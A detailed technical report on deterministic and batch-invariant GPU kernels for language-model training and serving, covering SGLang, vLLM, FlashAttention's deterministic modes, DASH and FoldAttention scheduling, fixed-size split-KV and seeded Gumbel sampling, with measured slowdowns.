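The framework slime uses SGLang to generate answers and Megatron to train. The configuration below comes from slime's *Reproducibility*, except for the last line, which comes from *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* by LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang.

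| Setting | What it is for |
|---|---|
| `pip uninstall flash_attn_3 -y` | Removes FlashAttention-3, so that training uses FlashAttention-2 with deterministic gradients |
| `--sglang-enable-deterministic-inference` | Makes SGLang generate answers with batch-invariant kernels |
| `--sglang-attention-backend flashinfer` | Selects an attention library for which SGLang fixes the size of each split |
| `--deterministic-mode` | Selects deterministic kernels in Megatron |
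| `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` | Keeps NCCL from changing its all-reduce method |
| `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` | Excludes nondeterministic kernels in Transformer Engine |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Fixes cuBLAS's workspace when several streams run |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True, warn_only=False)` | Switches PyTorch's remaining operations, or stops the run if one has no deterministic version |

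The answers also have to vary, since the model learns by comparing different attempts at the same problem. SGLang therefore makes its random choices repeatable. It uses a seed and a hash function to produce random-looking noise gᵢ for each candidate token i, then picks the token with the highest zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where zᵢ is the model's score and T is the temperature. The same inputs and seed always give the same token. Because the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each token is still drawn with its usual probability.

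LMSYS reports that two independent runs with Qwen3-8B produced identical training curves. This is good evidence that the recipe works, though a verifier would want matching hashes of the final weights, because a curve reduces billions of weights to one number per step. The smaller example in slime's documentation trains a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives nearly the same recipe with vLLM in place of SGLang. LMSYS timed only the generation of answers, so its figures don't show how much deterministic mode slows a complete run.

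### Measured costs of training

Zhuang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, though their software is now old (TensorFlow 2.4.1 with CUDA 11 and cuDNN 8). They trained ten image networks for 100 steps each, with batches of 64 images, on three NVIDIA GPUs. They also tested a six-layer convolutional network with different filter sizes. The table shows time ratios.

| Network | P100 | V100 | T4 |
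|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the ten networks | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Highest of the ten (VGG-19) | 2.11 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| Six layers, 1×1 filters | 2.84 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| Six layers, 7×7 filters | 7.46 | 2.41 | 1.96 |

In the most extreme case, deterministic training took 7.46 times as long, which is 646% more time and an 87% loss of throughput. The paper's abstract calls this an "overhead up to 746%", but 746% is the ratio of the two training times. Among the ten widely used networks, the largest throughput loss was 53%, for VGG-19 on a P100, while MobileNet on a V100 lost only about 1%.

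These ratios count only the time kernels spent running on the GPU. The effect on total training time could be smaller if the GPU often waits for data, or larger if the deterministic mode also slows the input pipeline. The comparison also combines two sources of slowdown, because the deterministic setting both turned off cuDNN's benchmark and excluded nondeterministic algorithms.

Another older figure is in the same broad range. Warden (2022), in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, cites a training run that took 3.75 times as long, 105 minutes instead of 28, after changes to make it deterministic.

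The 2026 guides give little basis for updating these numbers. AMD describes each setting's effect on performance in words, such as "slower GEMMs" (matrix multiplications). It recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation, not for production runs. NVIDIA warns in its TAO guide of slower training and higher memory use. Neither company gives a percentage, so the older ratios should not be applied to a large language model on current GPUs.

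### Why convolutional networks and transformers differ

Computing the gradient of a convolution can involve a small number of very long sums. In the six-layer network, the first layer with 7×7 filters has 2,352 weights. The gradient of each weight is a sum of about 3.2 million products for a batch of 64, taken from every position in every image. A fast kernel has to split such sums and may combine the parts with atomic additions.

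Convolutions also come in several algorithms, and the fastest one may not be deterministic. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to this narrower choice. In their profiles, GPU time in deterministic mode was concentrated in fewer kernels. The ratio also rose with filter size on every GPU, which fits this explanation because a convolution with 1×1 filters is just a matrix multiplication and has fewer special algorithms to lose. MobileNet does most of its arithmetic in 1×1 filters, whereas VGG-19 uses 3×3 filters throughout. In the six-layer network on a V100, quadrupling the number of channels raised the ratio from 1.32 to 1.54, but quadrupling the batch size raised it only to 1.34.

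Transformers spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, which cuBLAS already makes repeatable on NVIDIA GPUs. The main exception is the gradient of attention, so a deterministic mode's overhead depends heavily on how it computes that gradient. Unfused attention stores a score for every pair of tokens, which takes about 4.3 GB per layer in BF16 for one sequence of 8,192 tokens and 32 attention heads. A fused kernel with a fixed order of operations avoids storing all these scores.

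NVIDIA engineer tdophung (2026) removed XLA's deterministic flag from a test that trains a small convolutional network to recognize handwritten digits, because the test kept timing out, but left the flag on for the encoder tests. The difference in slowdown between convolutions and matrix multiplications may be smaller on AMD GPUs, where deterministic mode can slow matrix multiplications too. Primus turns off atomic additions in AMD's matrix library and disables PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up training by combining operations into fewer kernels.

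## How much does a deterministic attention gradient slow training?

The deterministic modes of the widely used FlashAttention kernels take about 20% longer to compute the attention gradient on an H100. Older deterministic kernels took more than 60% longer in the worst cases, while the best recent ones take 1 to 5% longer. A whole training step slows by less because the attention gradient is only part of it.

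### Why the query gradient crosses cores

Training alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each number affects the model's error.

In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. The forward pass compares each query with the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Let Q, K, V and O be matrices that hold the queries, keys, values and outputs, with one row per token. Let S be the scores, P the weights, D the head size (the number of columns in Q), and dX the gradient of any matrix X. Then

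dV = Pᵀ dO, dK = dSᵀ Q / √D, dQ = dS K / √D.

P and dS have one row per query and one column per key, so each entry in dK and dV is a sum over queries, and each entry in dQ is a sum over keys.

A fast kernel computes P and dS in small tiles and never stores them whole. Each core takes one block of keys and values and works through the query blocks. With two blocks of each, the work looks like this:

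| | Query block 1 | Query block 2 | Finished inside the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, key block 1 | tile (1, 1) | tile (1, 2) | dK and dV for key block 1 |
| Core 2, key block 2 | tile (2, 1) | tile (2, 2) | dK and dV for key block 2 |
| Needs both cores | dQ for query block 1 | dQ for query block 2 | |

Each core keeps its running totals for dK and dV in registers, its fastest memory, and always adds to them in the same order. Every core also contributes to each block of dQ, and by default the cores add these contributions atomically.

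Giving each core a block of queries instead would move the problem to dK and dV. A kernel can avoid it by making two passes, one divided by keys and one by queries, but it then has to read the keys and values twice. The forward pass usually doesn't have this problem in training, because one core computes the whole sum for a block of queries.

In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) ran each kernel three times on the same input. The ordinary mode of FlashAttention-3 produced identical bits in all three runs for only 1 of 73 input shapes, and that of FlashAttention-4 for only 3 of 141. Their deterministic modes produced identical bits every time.

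### How a fixed order makes cores wait

FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode uses a semaphore to make the cores add to each block of dQ in turn, from the first key block to the last. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) models the resulting delays by assuming every tile takes time c to compute and time a to add to dQ. The example here uses three cores, three key blocks, three query blocks, c = 4 and a = 1.

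Without a mask, every query attends to every key, so each core has three tiles and needs at least 15 units of time. All three cores start with query block 1 and finish computing at time 4. Core 1 adds first, core 2 waits one unit and core 3 waits two. After that the cores are staggered and never wait again, so the last one finishes at 17. A layer computes attention separately in several heads, but this delay occurs only once across all of them. For m heads on n cores, the total time is mn(c + a) + (n − 1)a.

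Language models usually have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Key block 1 is then paired with all three query blocks, key block 2 with two, and key block 3 with only the last. This removes three of the nine tiles but doesn't reduce the total time. Core 3 computes its only tile by time 4 but must wait to add it until cores 1 and 2 have added theirs for the same query block. Core 1 processes that block last and finishes it at 15, so core 3 finishes at 17. In the model, this idle time recurs for every head. A perfectly balanced schedule would take m(n + 1)(c + a)/2, little more than half as long when there are many cores.

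Real kernels do better than this, partly because they fill some of the waiting time with tiles from other heads. Qiang and colleagues use the model to guide scheduling, not to predict running times. On H800 GPUs, they measured throughput up to 37.9% lower in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, which corresponds to r = 1.61.

### How DASH shortens the waits

DASH changes the order in which each core visits the query blocks and the order of the additions to match. For attention without a mask, each core starts one block further along:

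| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1 | query block 1 | query block 2 | query block 3 |
| Core 2 | query block 2 | query block 3 | query block 1 |
| Core 3 | query block 3 | query block 1 | query block 2 |

No two cores work on the same query block at once, so all three finish at 15. The order of additions now differs between query blocks, but it is the same on every run. Block 1, for example, always receives its contributions from core 1, then core 3, then core 2.

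Qiang and colleagues prove that this schedule is optimal in their model. Suppose that every core has an equally long chain of identical tasks. Making one core wait for another then adds no time if and only if the point it waits for is no further along the other core's chain than the waiting point is along its own. Two cores that handle the same query block at the same moment break this condition, because one has to wait for the other to finish.

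For causal masks, the simpler of DASH's two schedules processes the query blocks in descending order. Every core then starts with the last query block, the only one they all share. In the example, core 3 finishes at time 7 instead of 17 and can start on the next head, where it takes the longest job.

The other schedule gives each core a long job and a short one. With four key blocks of 4, 3, 2 and 1 tiles, pairing the first with the last and the second with the third gives two cores five tiles each. The cores first process the rectangle of tiles where the earlier key blocks meet the later query blocks, with each core starting one block further along than the previous one, as they would without a mask. The remaining two triangles of tiles fit together to fill the rest of the schedule without gaps.

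DASH increased the throughput of the deterministic backward pass by a factor of up to 1.28. If the largest gain occurred in the same setting as the largest slowdown, which it may not, r would fall from 1.61 to 1.26, so some slowdown would remain.

The schedule that is best in theory was not always fastest in practice:

- Without a mask, the staggered schedule was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's at the longest length tested, 16,384 tokens. One head then occupies 128 cores, which signal each other through the GPU's shared cache. A signal takes about 200 clock cycles to a nearby part of the cache and more than 500 to a distant part, but the model assumes that signals take no time.
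- With a causal mask, the paired schedule was fastest at head size 64. At head size 128, its extra bookkeeping took about ten more registers per thread, which could push the total past the hardware's limit. Moving the excess to slower memory then lost more time than the schedule saved. The descending order was faster there.

DASH ran a whole transformer block, forward and backward, 2–10% faster than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode for three language models at sequence lengths of 8K to 32K tokens. The average speedup over all the models tested was about 5%.

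Achanta's later comparison on an H100 is less favourable to DASH. It implies that DASH was 3–5% faster than FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode on the kinds of input DASH was designed for, but about 2% slower on eight input shapes taken from models. Achanta also had to fix a masking error in DASH's code that had made some gradients at head size 64 15 to 60 times less accurate than those of other kernels. Comparing hashes would not have revealed this error, because a verifier running the same kernel would have got the same wrong gradients.

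### The ordered modes on newer GPUs

FlashAttention-4, written for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, also makes cores take turns. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) write that this is slow because cores have to wait and because each one has to execute a memory fence, an instruction that makes the core's signal visible to the rest of the GPU.

For causal masks, the kernel starts each core at the first query block that its keys can affect and orders the additions from the last key block to the first, so no core waits to make its first addition. In the three-core example, no core waits at any point, and the cores finish at times 15, 10 and 5.

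The published figures for this mode disagree. Zadouri and colleagues report up to 75% of the speed of a nondeterministic version on a B200, so r is at least 1.33. They did not use the fastest version as their baseline. That version has pairs of thread blocks share work and needs half as many atomic additions. The kernel's announcement, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, reports up to about 85–90%, so r is at least about 1.11–1.18, but it does not specify the baseline.

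Achanta found that on an H100, the deterministic mode took 24% longer than the ordinary mode for FlashAttention-3 and 19% longer for FlashAttention-4, reducing throughput by 19% and 16%.

The slowdown also depends on the model's design. Many language models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents an 8-bit attention kernel for Blackwell, reports a slowdown from a deterministic order for dQ of 5–12% when every head has its own keys and 20–34% with grouped queries. The difference is smaller in Achanta's averages for FlashAttention-4, which work out to about 13% more time when every head has its own keys and 20% with groups of eight. Grouped queries probably add to the slowdown partly because dK and dV can also need sums across cores when several heads share keys.

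### FoldAttention's order-free sum

Achanta's own kernel, FoldAttention, removes the need for an order by turning each contribution into an integer before adding it. Let g₁, …, g_C be the contributions of C thread blocks to one number in dQ, and let B be an upper limit on the sum of their absolute values. The kernel works in four steps:

1. It computes a scale α = 2^(b − ⌈log₂ B⌉), where b is 30 for dQ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.
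2. Each thread block multiplies its contribution by α and rounds the result to the nearest integer.
3. The thread blocks add these integers to a shared 32-bit total in whatever order they finish.
4. A final pass divides the total by α.

For example, with b = 10 and B = 4, the scale is 2⁸ = 256. The contributions 0.3, −1.2 and 1.1 become the integers 77, −307 and 282, which sum to 52 in any order. Dividing by 256 gives 0.203, close to the exact sum of 0.2. With b = 30, the steps between representable values are about a million times smaller.

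The total can't overflow, because scaling brings the sum of absolute values to at most 2^b and rounding adds at most one half per contribution. Every subtotal therefore stays below 2^(b+1) as long as the number of contributions, C, is less than 2^(b+1). Integer addition is exact when nothing overflows, so adding the contributions in any order gives the same bits.

NVIDIA's order-independent accumulator, described earlier, needs several exponent bins because it has no limit on the size of its inputs. In attention, finding such a limit takes little computation. The weights for each query sum to 1, so the largest values in K, V, dO and a few related quantities limit the size of dQ. A preparatory kernel finds these maxima, and every thread block gets the same scale because a maximum doesn't depend on order. Multiplying by α takes almost no extra time because the kernel adds the corresponding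 exponent inside an exponential that attention already computes.

On eight model shapes with at least 16K tokens, FoldAttention's backward pass was 1.29 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, 1.23 times as fast as FlashAttention-4's, and 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic kernel. But the last comparison also reflects other improvements in the kernel, and FoldAttention was about 3% slower than the fastest nondeterministic kernel in separate tests where every head had its own keys. Changing only the additions for dQ to ordinary floating-point atomic additions made FoldAttention's kernel 1.0% faster, which is a better measure of the slowdown from determinism.

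With the deterministic attention gradient, the time for a complete training step of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with the nondeterministic kernels. Three 2,000-step training runs produced identical weights, which is the evidence a verifier of training would want. The final validation loss was 3.946, within the other kernels' range of 3.939 to 3.951.

The fixed scale can reduce precision in very small gradients. Achanta compared six samples from training, and in each the overall error of dQ was nearly the same as FlashAttention-3's. In one sample, however, 2.2% of the numbers were at least a million times smaller than the largest, and their median relative error was 46%, compared with 0.47% for FlashAttention-3. The kernel runs only on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, so these results don't yet extend to Blackwell.

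### Storing the contributions instead

TurboPairFormer, Ran and colleagues' protein-folding kernel, stores each core's contribution to the query gradient, dQ, and sums the contributions later. At head size 32, adding in no fixed order saved a little time, all of it in computing the gradient of a bias shared by many attention computations.

At head size 32, replacing stored sums with atomic additions for the query gradient alone made the backward pass 18.9–21.5% slower when adding single numbers and 4.2–8.3% slower when adding whole tiles. With 768 positions, the single-number additions sent 99.1 million requests to the GPU's shared cache, whereas a separate kernel read and added all the stored sums in 0.63 milliseconds. At head size 16, atomic additions of whole tiles made the backward pass 5.2–7.2% faster than stored sums did.

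Ran and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of determinism on speed. The stored sums are in BF16 and the atomic additions in FP32, so the deterministic version moves half as many bytes per contribution and rounds each one more coarsely. They also didn't test semaphores. The stored sums took 1.69 GiB of memory in the largest case, compared with 288 MiB for a single FP32 total.

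Large training runs already use kernels of this kind. DeepSeek-V4 gives each core its own buffer and then adds the buffers in a fixed order. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained deterministically throughout. Its kernel for attention's gradient adds tiles in a fixed order using limited extra memory. The kernel ran at 0.95 times the speed of the nondeterministic version (r = 1.05) and 1.6 times the speed of the developers' original deterministic kernel, which must therefore have had r of about 1.7. The report also describes a deterministic scatter-add that was as fast as the nondeterministic one, unlike the slow `index_add` in PyTorch tests from 2024.

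### From a slower kernel to a slower training step

Let f be the fraction of an ordinary training step spent on attention's backward pass, and r the kernel's time ratio. If everything else takes as long as before, the time ratio for the whole step is

r_step = (1 − f) + f·r = 1 + f(r − 1).

If attention's backward pass takes a quarter of the step and becomes 24% slower, the step takes 6% longer.

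The fraction f grows with the length of the text, because attention's work grows with the square of the length and the rest grows in proportion to it. *LazyFlash* (2026) makes it possible to estimate f, because its method speeds up only attention's backward pass. If a kernel that is s times as fast makes the whole step t times as fast, then f = (1 − 1/t)/(1 − 1/s). At 8K tokens, s was 2.77 and t was 1.20, so f was about 26%. The same calculation gives 35% at 16K tokens and 48% at 32K. Applying these fractions to the kernel ratios above gives the following estimates of r_step:

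| Deterministic kernel | Kernel's r | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAttention, against atomic additions in the same kernel | 1.01 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.005 |
| LongCat-Flash | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention-4 on an H100 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| FlashAttention-3 on an H100 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| FlashAttention-3, worst case on an H800 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.29 |

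The first row agrees with the 0.5% that Achanta measured for a whole step. The other rows are rougher because r changes with length and the fractions come from one fine-tuning setup. The formula also assumes the GPU does no other useful work while attention's backward pass runs, and it leaves out the slowdown from making other operations deterministic.

Attention can take a much smaller share of the time in other models. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that in a model with about two trillion parameters, standard attention, forward and backward together, accounted for 3% of GPU activity at 8K tokens and 64% at 1M. The backward pass does about five sevenths of attention's arithmetic. If it also takes five sevenths of attention's time, a kernel with r = 1.24 would lengthen the step by about 0.5% at 8K tokens and 11% at 1M.

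## How are matrix multiplication and attention made independent of the batch?

Ordinary kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch, to keep as many cores busy as possible. Batch-invariant kernels divide it the same way for every batch, even when that leaves cores idle.

The serving engines vLLM and SGLang build on the design that Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Most steps in a language model act on each number separately, so they contain no sums to regroup. The three operations that do contain sums are RMSNorm (a normalization layer), matrix multiplication and attention. A kernel may still split a sum according to its length, such as the width of a layer or the number of earlier tokens, because that length is the same when the request runs again.

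### RMSNorm keeps each row on one core

RMSNorm rescales the numbers that represent a token so that their typical size is about 1. For a row x₁, …, x_d it computes

yⱼ = wⱼxⱼ / √(ε + (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d),

where the wⱼ are learned weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The only sum is the sum of squares.

The batch-invariant kernel gives each row to a single core. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn, but the order of additions within a row stays the same. In vLLM's source code, one thread block reads the row in pieces of equal width and adds the squares of the numbers in each piece to a total in FP32. The code computes log-softmax, which turns the model's final scores into log-probabilities, in much the same way, using pieces of 1,024 numbers.

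Small batches are harder because they can leave most of the GPU idle. With four rows on an H100, 128 of the 132 cores are unused, and an ordinary kernel might split each row across several cores to use them. Thinking Machines Lab suggests accepting the idle cores, since a small batch usually finishes quickly. The alternative is to split every row the same way at every batch size, which helps small batches but gives large ones more parallelism than they need.

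Gond and colleagues compared two batch-invariant versions of RMSNorm with SGLang's default kernel, which is not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel took up to about 1.5 times as long as the default, and a version in plain Python took up to about seven times as long. Some of the Python version's slowdown comes from running several separate operations that the default kernel combines into one, not from batch invariance.

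### Matrix multiplication uses one tile size

For a batch of M tokens, a layer multiplies an M × K matrix of inputs by a K × N matrix of weights, and each number in the output is a sum of K products. Thinking Machines Lab tested how much the batch can affect the results, using inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. The results for one row differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether it was multiplied alone or together with 2,047 other rows. These inputs exaggerate the effect because the running totals can reach about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart.

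The batch-invariant kernel cuts the output into tiles of a fixed size and gives each tile to a core. In BF16, the version in vLLM's source code uses tiles of 128 by 128 and adds up the K products behind each output number in steps of 64. If K is 4,096, the kernel computes every output number in the same 64 steps, in the same order. If the output width, N, is also 4,096, a batch of 1 to 128 tokens needs 32 tiles, and a batch of 2,048 needs 512. A larger batch can add tiles, but it doesn't change how the kernel sums each output number.

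The kernel also has to use the same tensor-core instruction for every batch size, because a different instruction may add the products in a different order. Tensor cores are the GPU's matrix units, and each instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers. One H100 instruction, for example, computes 64 by 128 outputs and adds 16 products to each. Libraries normally choose a smaller instruction for a small batch, and the fastest kernels for a single token usually don't use tensor cores at all. The batch-invariant kernel keeps its large instruction even then, so a single token occupies one row of a tile and the other 127 rows are padding.

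This wastes time in two ways. With only 32 tiles, 100 of the H100's cores are idle, and split-K would have used some of them. Thinking Machines Lab considers this tolerable because N is usually large in language models. The running time also rises in jumps. In the example above, going from 512 to 513 tokens raises the tile count from 128 to 160. If each core handles one tile at a time, the last 28 tiles wait for a second round, so one extra token can nearly double the time. An ordinary library reduces these jumps by changing the tile size.

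### Why stream-K is worse than split-K

Split-K usually breaks batch invariance, but it keeps position invariance because it divides every tile at the same points. Stream-K, a related method, also breaks position invariance.

Stream-K divides the total work evenly among the cores, even if one core's share ends partway through a tile. Suppose there are three tiles, each with four steps along K, and four cores. Each core then gets three steps:

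| | Work |
|---|---|
| Core 1 | tile 1, steps 1–3 |
| Core 2 | tile 1, step 4; tile 2, steps 1–2 |
| Core 3 | tile 2, steps 3–4; tile 3, step 1 |
| Core 4 | tile 3, steps 2–4 |

All four cores finish together, but the kernel groups the sums in tile 1 as 3 + 1 steps, those in tile 2 as 2 + 2, and those in tile 3 as 1 + 3. A request that moves from tile 1 to tile 2 can therefore get different bits even if the batch shape stays the same. A verifier who wanted to replace the other requests with padding would also need to know the request's original position in the batch.

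### How much slower the matrix kernel is

Thinking Machines Lab reports that its batch-invariant matrix kernel loses about 20% of performance compared with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested the same kernels on a matrix shape from the model Llama-3.1-8B. cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, so r was about 2.7 and the loss was 63%.

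Gond and colleagues attribute the gap to the kernel not using split-K or several features of newer GPUs, such as dedicated hardware for moving tiles through memory. The unused hardware features probably matter more for the peak figures, because kernels reach their peak with large batches, which have enough tiles to keep the GPU busy without split-K. If so, most of the 63% gap comes from an unoptimized kernel rather than from the fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab also describes its kernel as unoptimized.

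Restricting cuBLAS can avoid the need for a slow replacement. vLLM does this on Hopper GPUs with PyTorch versions before 2.10, by setting the workspace variable described earlier to `:16:8` and shrinking a second workspace to almost nothing. Split-K needs workspace to store its partial sums, so cuBLAS has to choose other kernels. According to a comment in vLLM's code, split-K is the only thing that breaks batch invariance on Hopper. The restriction wasn't enough on the B200 with PyTorch 2.9, where cuBLAS switches to a special kernel for a batch of one, so vLLM uses its own kernel there.

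These choices vary by engine and version. In 2026 tests by Xin and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode used kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language, while SGLang's used DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's matrix library. Both modes are batch-invariant, but their outputs can still differ from each other. A prover therefore has to record that the mode was on and which engine and version it used.

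### When the tile can change without changing the bits

A single tile size is sufficient for batch invariance but not always necessary. The height and width of an output tile determine which sums a core computes, but not necessarily the order of additions within each sum. Two tile shapes can give the same bits if both add the K products in the same order and use instructions that round the same way. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a recent version in which the tile sizes for BF16 layers vary with the batch size on some NVIDIA GPUs.

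It is hard to tell from the source code whether two configurations produce the same bits, so Xin and colleagues tested them. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 configurations tuned for different batch sizes all gave the same bits as the one that SGLang's deterministic mode always uses. But when they changed the tile width in FlashAttention-3 on a small Llama model, 31 of 32 log-probabilities changed, probably because the tile width determines how many keys the kernel processes together, so changing it regroups a sum.

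A kernel can also split a sum and stay batch-invariant if it uses the same split for every batch. vLLM now does this for LoRA, which adapts a model by adding small matrices. One of LoRA's multiplications has long sums but few outputs, so keeping each sum on one core would leave most of the GPU idle. vLLM always divides these sums into eight parts and adds the parts in a fixed order.

### Attention must ignore where the cache ends

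Attention is harder because its sums run over the preceding text, which a serving engine may process in one step or in many. The engine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. When the engine computes attention for the 1,000th token of a request, the cache might hold keys and values for 999 tokens if the engine is decoding, or for none if it processes the whole text at once. The order of additions has to be the same in both cases.

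Some kernels process cached and new tokens separately, which breaks this rule. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes keys in blocks of 32. With 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, the cached part fills blocks of 32, 32 and 16, and the new part fills blocks of 32 and 16, making five blocks in total. If the same 128 tokens arrive together, they fill four blocks of 32. The block boundaries differ, so the sums can round differently.

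The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts. The kernel then reads one continuous list of 128 keys in both cases and always divides it into the same four blocks.

### Fixed split size

In prefill, the usual kernel assigns blocks of queries to different cores, and each core goes through all the keys its queries need. In decode, each request has only one new query, so this approach leaves most cores idle unless the batch is large. A request with a long context could also take a very long time if one core computed the whole sum. Split-KV, which divides the keys among cores, is therefore much harder to give up than split-K.

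With split-KV, each core processes one part of the key-value cache. Let zⱼ be the query's score for key j and vⱼ the corresponding value. For its part s, a core computes

mₛ = max zⱼ, ℓₛ = Σ exp(zⱼ − mₛ), oₛ = Σ exp(zⱼ − mₛ)vⱼ,

where the maximum and both sums run over the keys in that part. A final step takes m, the largest of the mₛ, and computes the output as

Σₛ exp(mₛ − m)oₛ / Σₛ exp(mₛ − m)ℓₛ.

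Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The formula gives the same output for any division into parts in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, moving one key from one part to another can change the last bits of both sums.

Suppose a request has 1,000 keys in the cache. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of splits that keeps the GPU busy and divides the keys evenly. The batch-invariant kernel keeps the size of each split constant and lets the number vary:

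| Batch | Even division | Splits of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, kernel chooses four splits | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| Larger, kernel chooses two splits | 500, 500 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |

Only the right-hand column is independent of the other requests. If every batch used four splits, the boundaries would still move when the engine processed a different number of the request's own tokens at once. For the query of token 995, four equal splits have boundaries after keys 250, 500 and 750 if the engine prefills all 1,000 tokens together. If it decodes token 995 by itself, there are only 995 keys, and the boundaries move to 249, 498 and 747. With splits of 256 keys, the boundaries are at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

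The fixed split size is a compromise. If a model has eight sets of keys and values per layer, a single request with 1,000 keys is divided into 32 pieces of work, far fewer than the number of cores on an H100. Smaller splits would use more cores but create more partial results to combine, even in large batches that don't need the extra parallelism.

Thinking Machines Lab's first code release did not include the changes needed for fixed-size splits. LMSYS describes how SGLang added them for two of its attention libraries, FlashInfer and a set of Triton kernels. For FlashAttention-3, SGLang set the number of splits to one. This is the only constant number that always works, because a single split has no internal boundaries, but one core then has to process a long context alone. Xin and colleagues later rebuilt FlashAttention-3 to support fixed-size splits.

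### How SGLang cuts up long prompts

SGLang divides long prompts into chunks and processes a limited number of tokens in each step. By default it fills each chunk as much as possible, so where one prompt is cut can depend on the length of another.

LMSYS gives an example with two prompts, A and B, of 6,000 tokens each. A chunk holds 8,192 tokens. The attention kernel uses splits of 2,048, so each prompt divides into units of 2,048, 2,048 and 1,904 tokens. The first chunk has room for all of A and 2,192 tokens of B, which is B's first unit plus 144 tokens of its second. If A had only 5,000 tokens, the chunk would take 1,144 tokens of B's second unit instead, and this different cut could change the bits of B's result.

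SGLang's deterministic mode allows cuts only at multiples of the split size. In the example, the first chunk contains A and the first unit of B, and the whole second unit goes in the next chunk. This leaves 144 of the 8,192 places empty, a little under 2%. The unused space can't exceed one split, so smaller splits waste less of each chunk.

When several requests start with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the engine can also save work by keeping that text's keys and values in a shared prefix cache. Outputs can still be repeatable bit for bit if the stored numbers match those a fresh computation would give. SGLang's *deterministic inference* lists prefix caching as available in deterministic mode with FlashAttention-3 and Triton but not with FlashInfer. It also shows that the default attention library depends on the GPU, so a verifier with a newer card than the prover may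 have to select the prover's library by name.

### Seeded sampling

Batch-invariant kernels make the model's scores repeatable, but most services then choose each token at random, and ordinary sampling can still depend on the batch. For instance, if all requests share one random number generator, the number a request receives depends on how many other requests used the generator before it.

SGLang avoids this by generating the Gumbel noise described earlier from a seed for each request. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 at temperature 1. If one seed adds noise of 0.3 and 0.8, the totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so SGLang picks the second token. If another seed adds 0.9 and 0.1, the totals are 2.9 and 2.0, so it picks the first. Over many seeds, it picks the first token 52.5% of the time, which matches the probability given by the scores.

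Fixing the seed does not replace batch-invariant kernels, because a change in the last bits of the scores could still change which token is chosen when two candidates are almost tied. The current version of SGLang accepts a `sampling_seed` with each request even when deterministic mode is off, so a prover could record a seed for every answer and still be unable to reproduce some of them. In deterministic mode, a request without a seed gets 42, so reinforcement learning has to supply a different seed for each answer to the same prompt to keep the answers from being identical.

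### What the demonstrations established

The 1,000 completions from Qwen3-235B described earlier are a simple test of the whole design. Thinking Machines Lab used the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and generated 1,000 tokens for each completion. Ordinary kernels produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for one prompt, but matching text is a weaker test than matching scores, because small changes in the scores often don't change the chosen token.

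LMSYS ran more varied tests on the smaller model Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials each. One repeated a prompt at different batch sizes, another mixed short and long prompts, and a third took prompts of different lengths from the same long text. In normal mode, the number of distinct outputs ranged from 1 to 18. FlashInfer produced the most, with a shared prefix of 2,048 tokens. In deterministic mode, every test gave one distinct output with all three attention libraries.

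In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Thinking Machines Lab compared the token probabilities computed by a serving engine and a training program. The engine generated answers one token at a time, and the training program then recalculated each token's probability with the complete text available. The lab had modified the training program to match the engine's arithmetic bit for bit. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by KL divergence, stayed at exactly zero throughout the run.

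A verifier that checks a complete answer in one pass does the same task as the training program. The experiment shows that one pass can reproduce token-by-token generation bit for bit if both use matching kernels. The small differences also mattered to the developers, because the model's reward collapsed partway through training without matching arithmetic or a statistical correction.

### DeepSeek-V4's two attention kernels

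DeepSeek built its own batch-invariant kernels for two large production models that it released in April 2026. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the aim was for pre-training, post-training and serving to agree bit for bit. The report defines batch invariance only as independence from a token's position in the batch, but the kernels it describes also handle changes in batch size.

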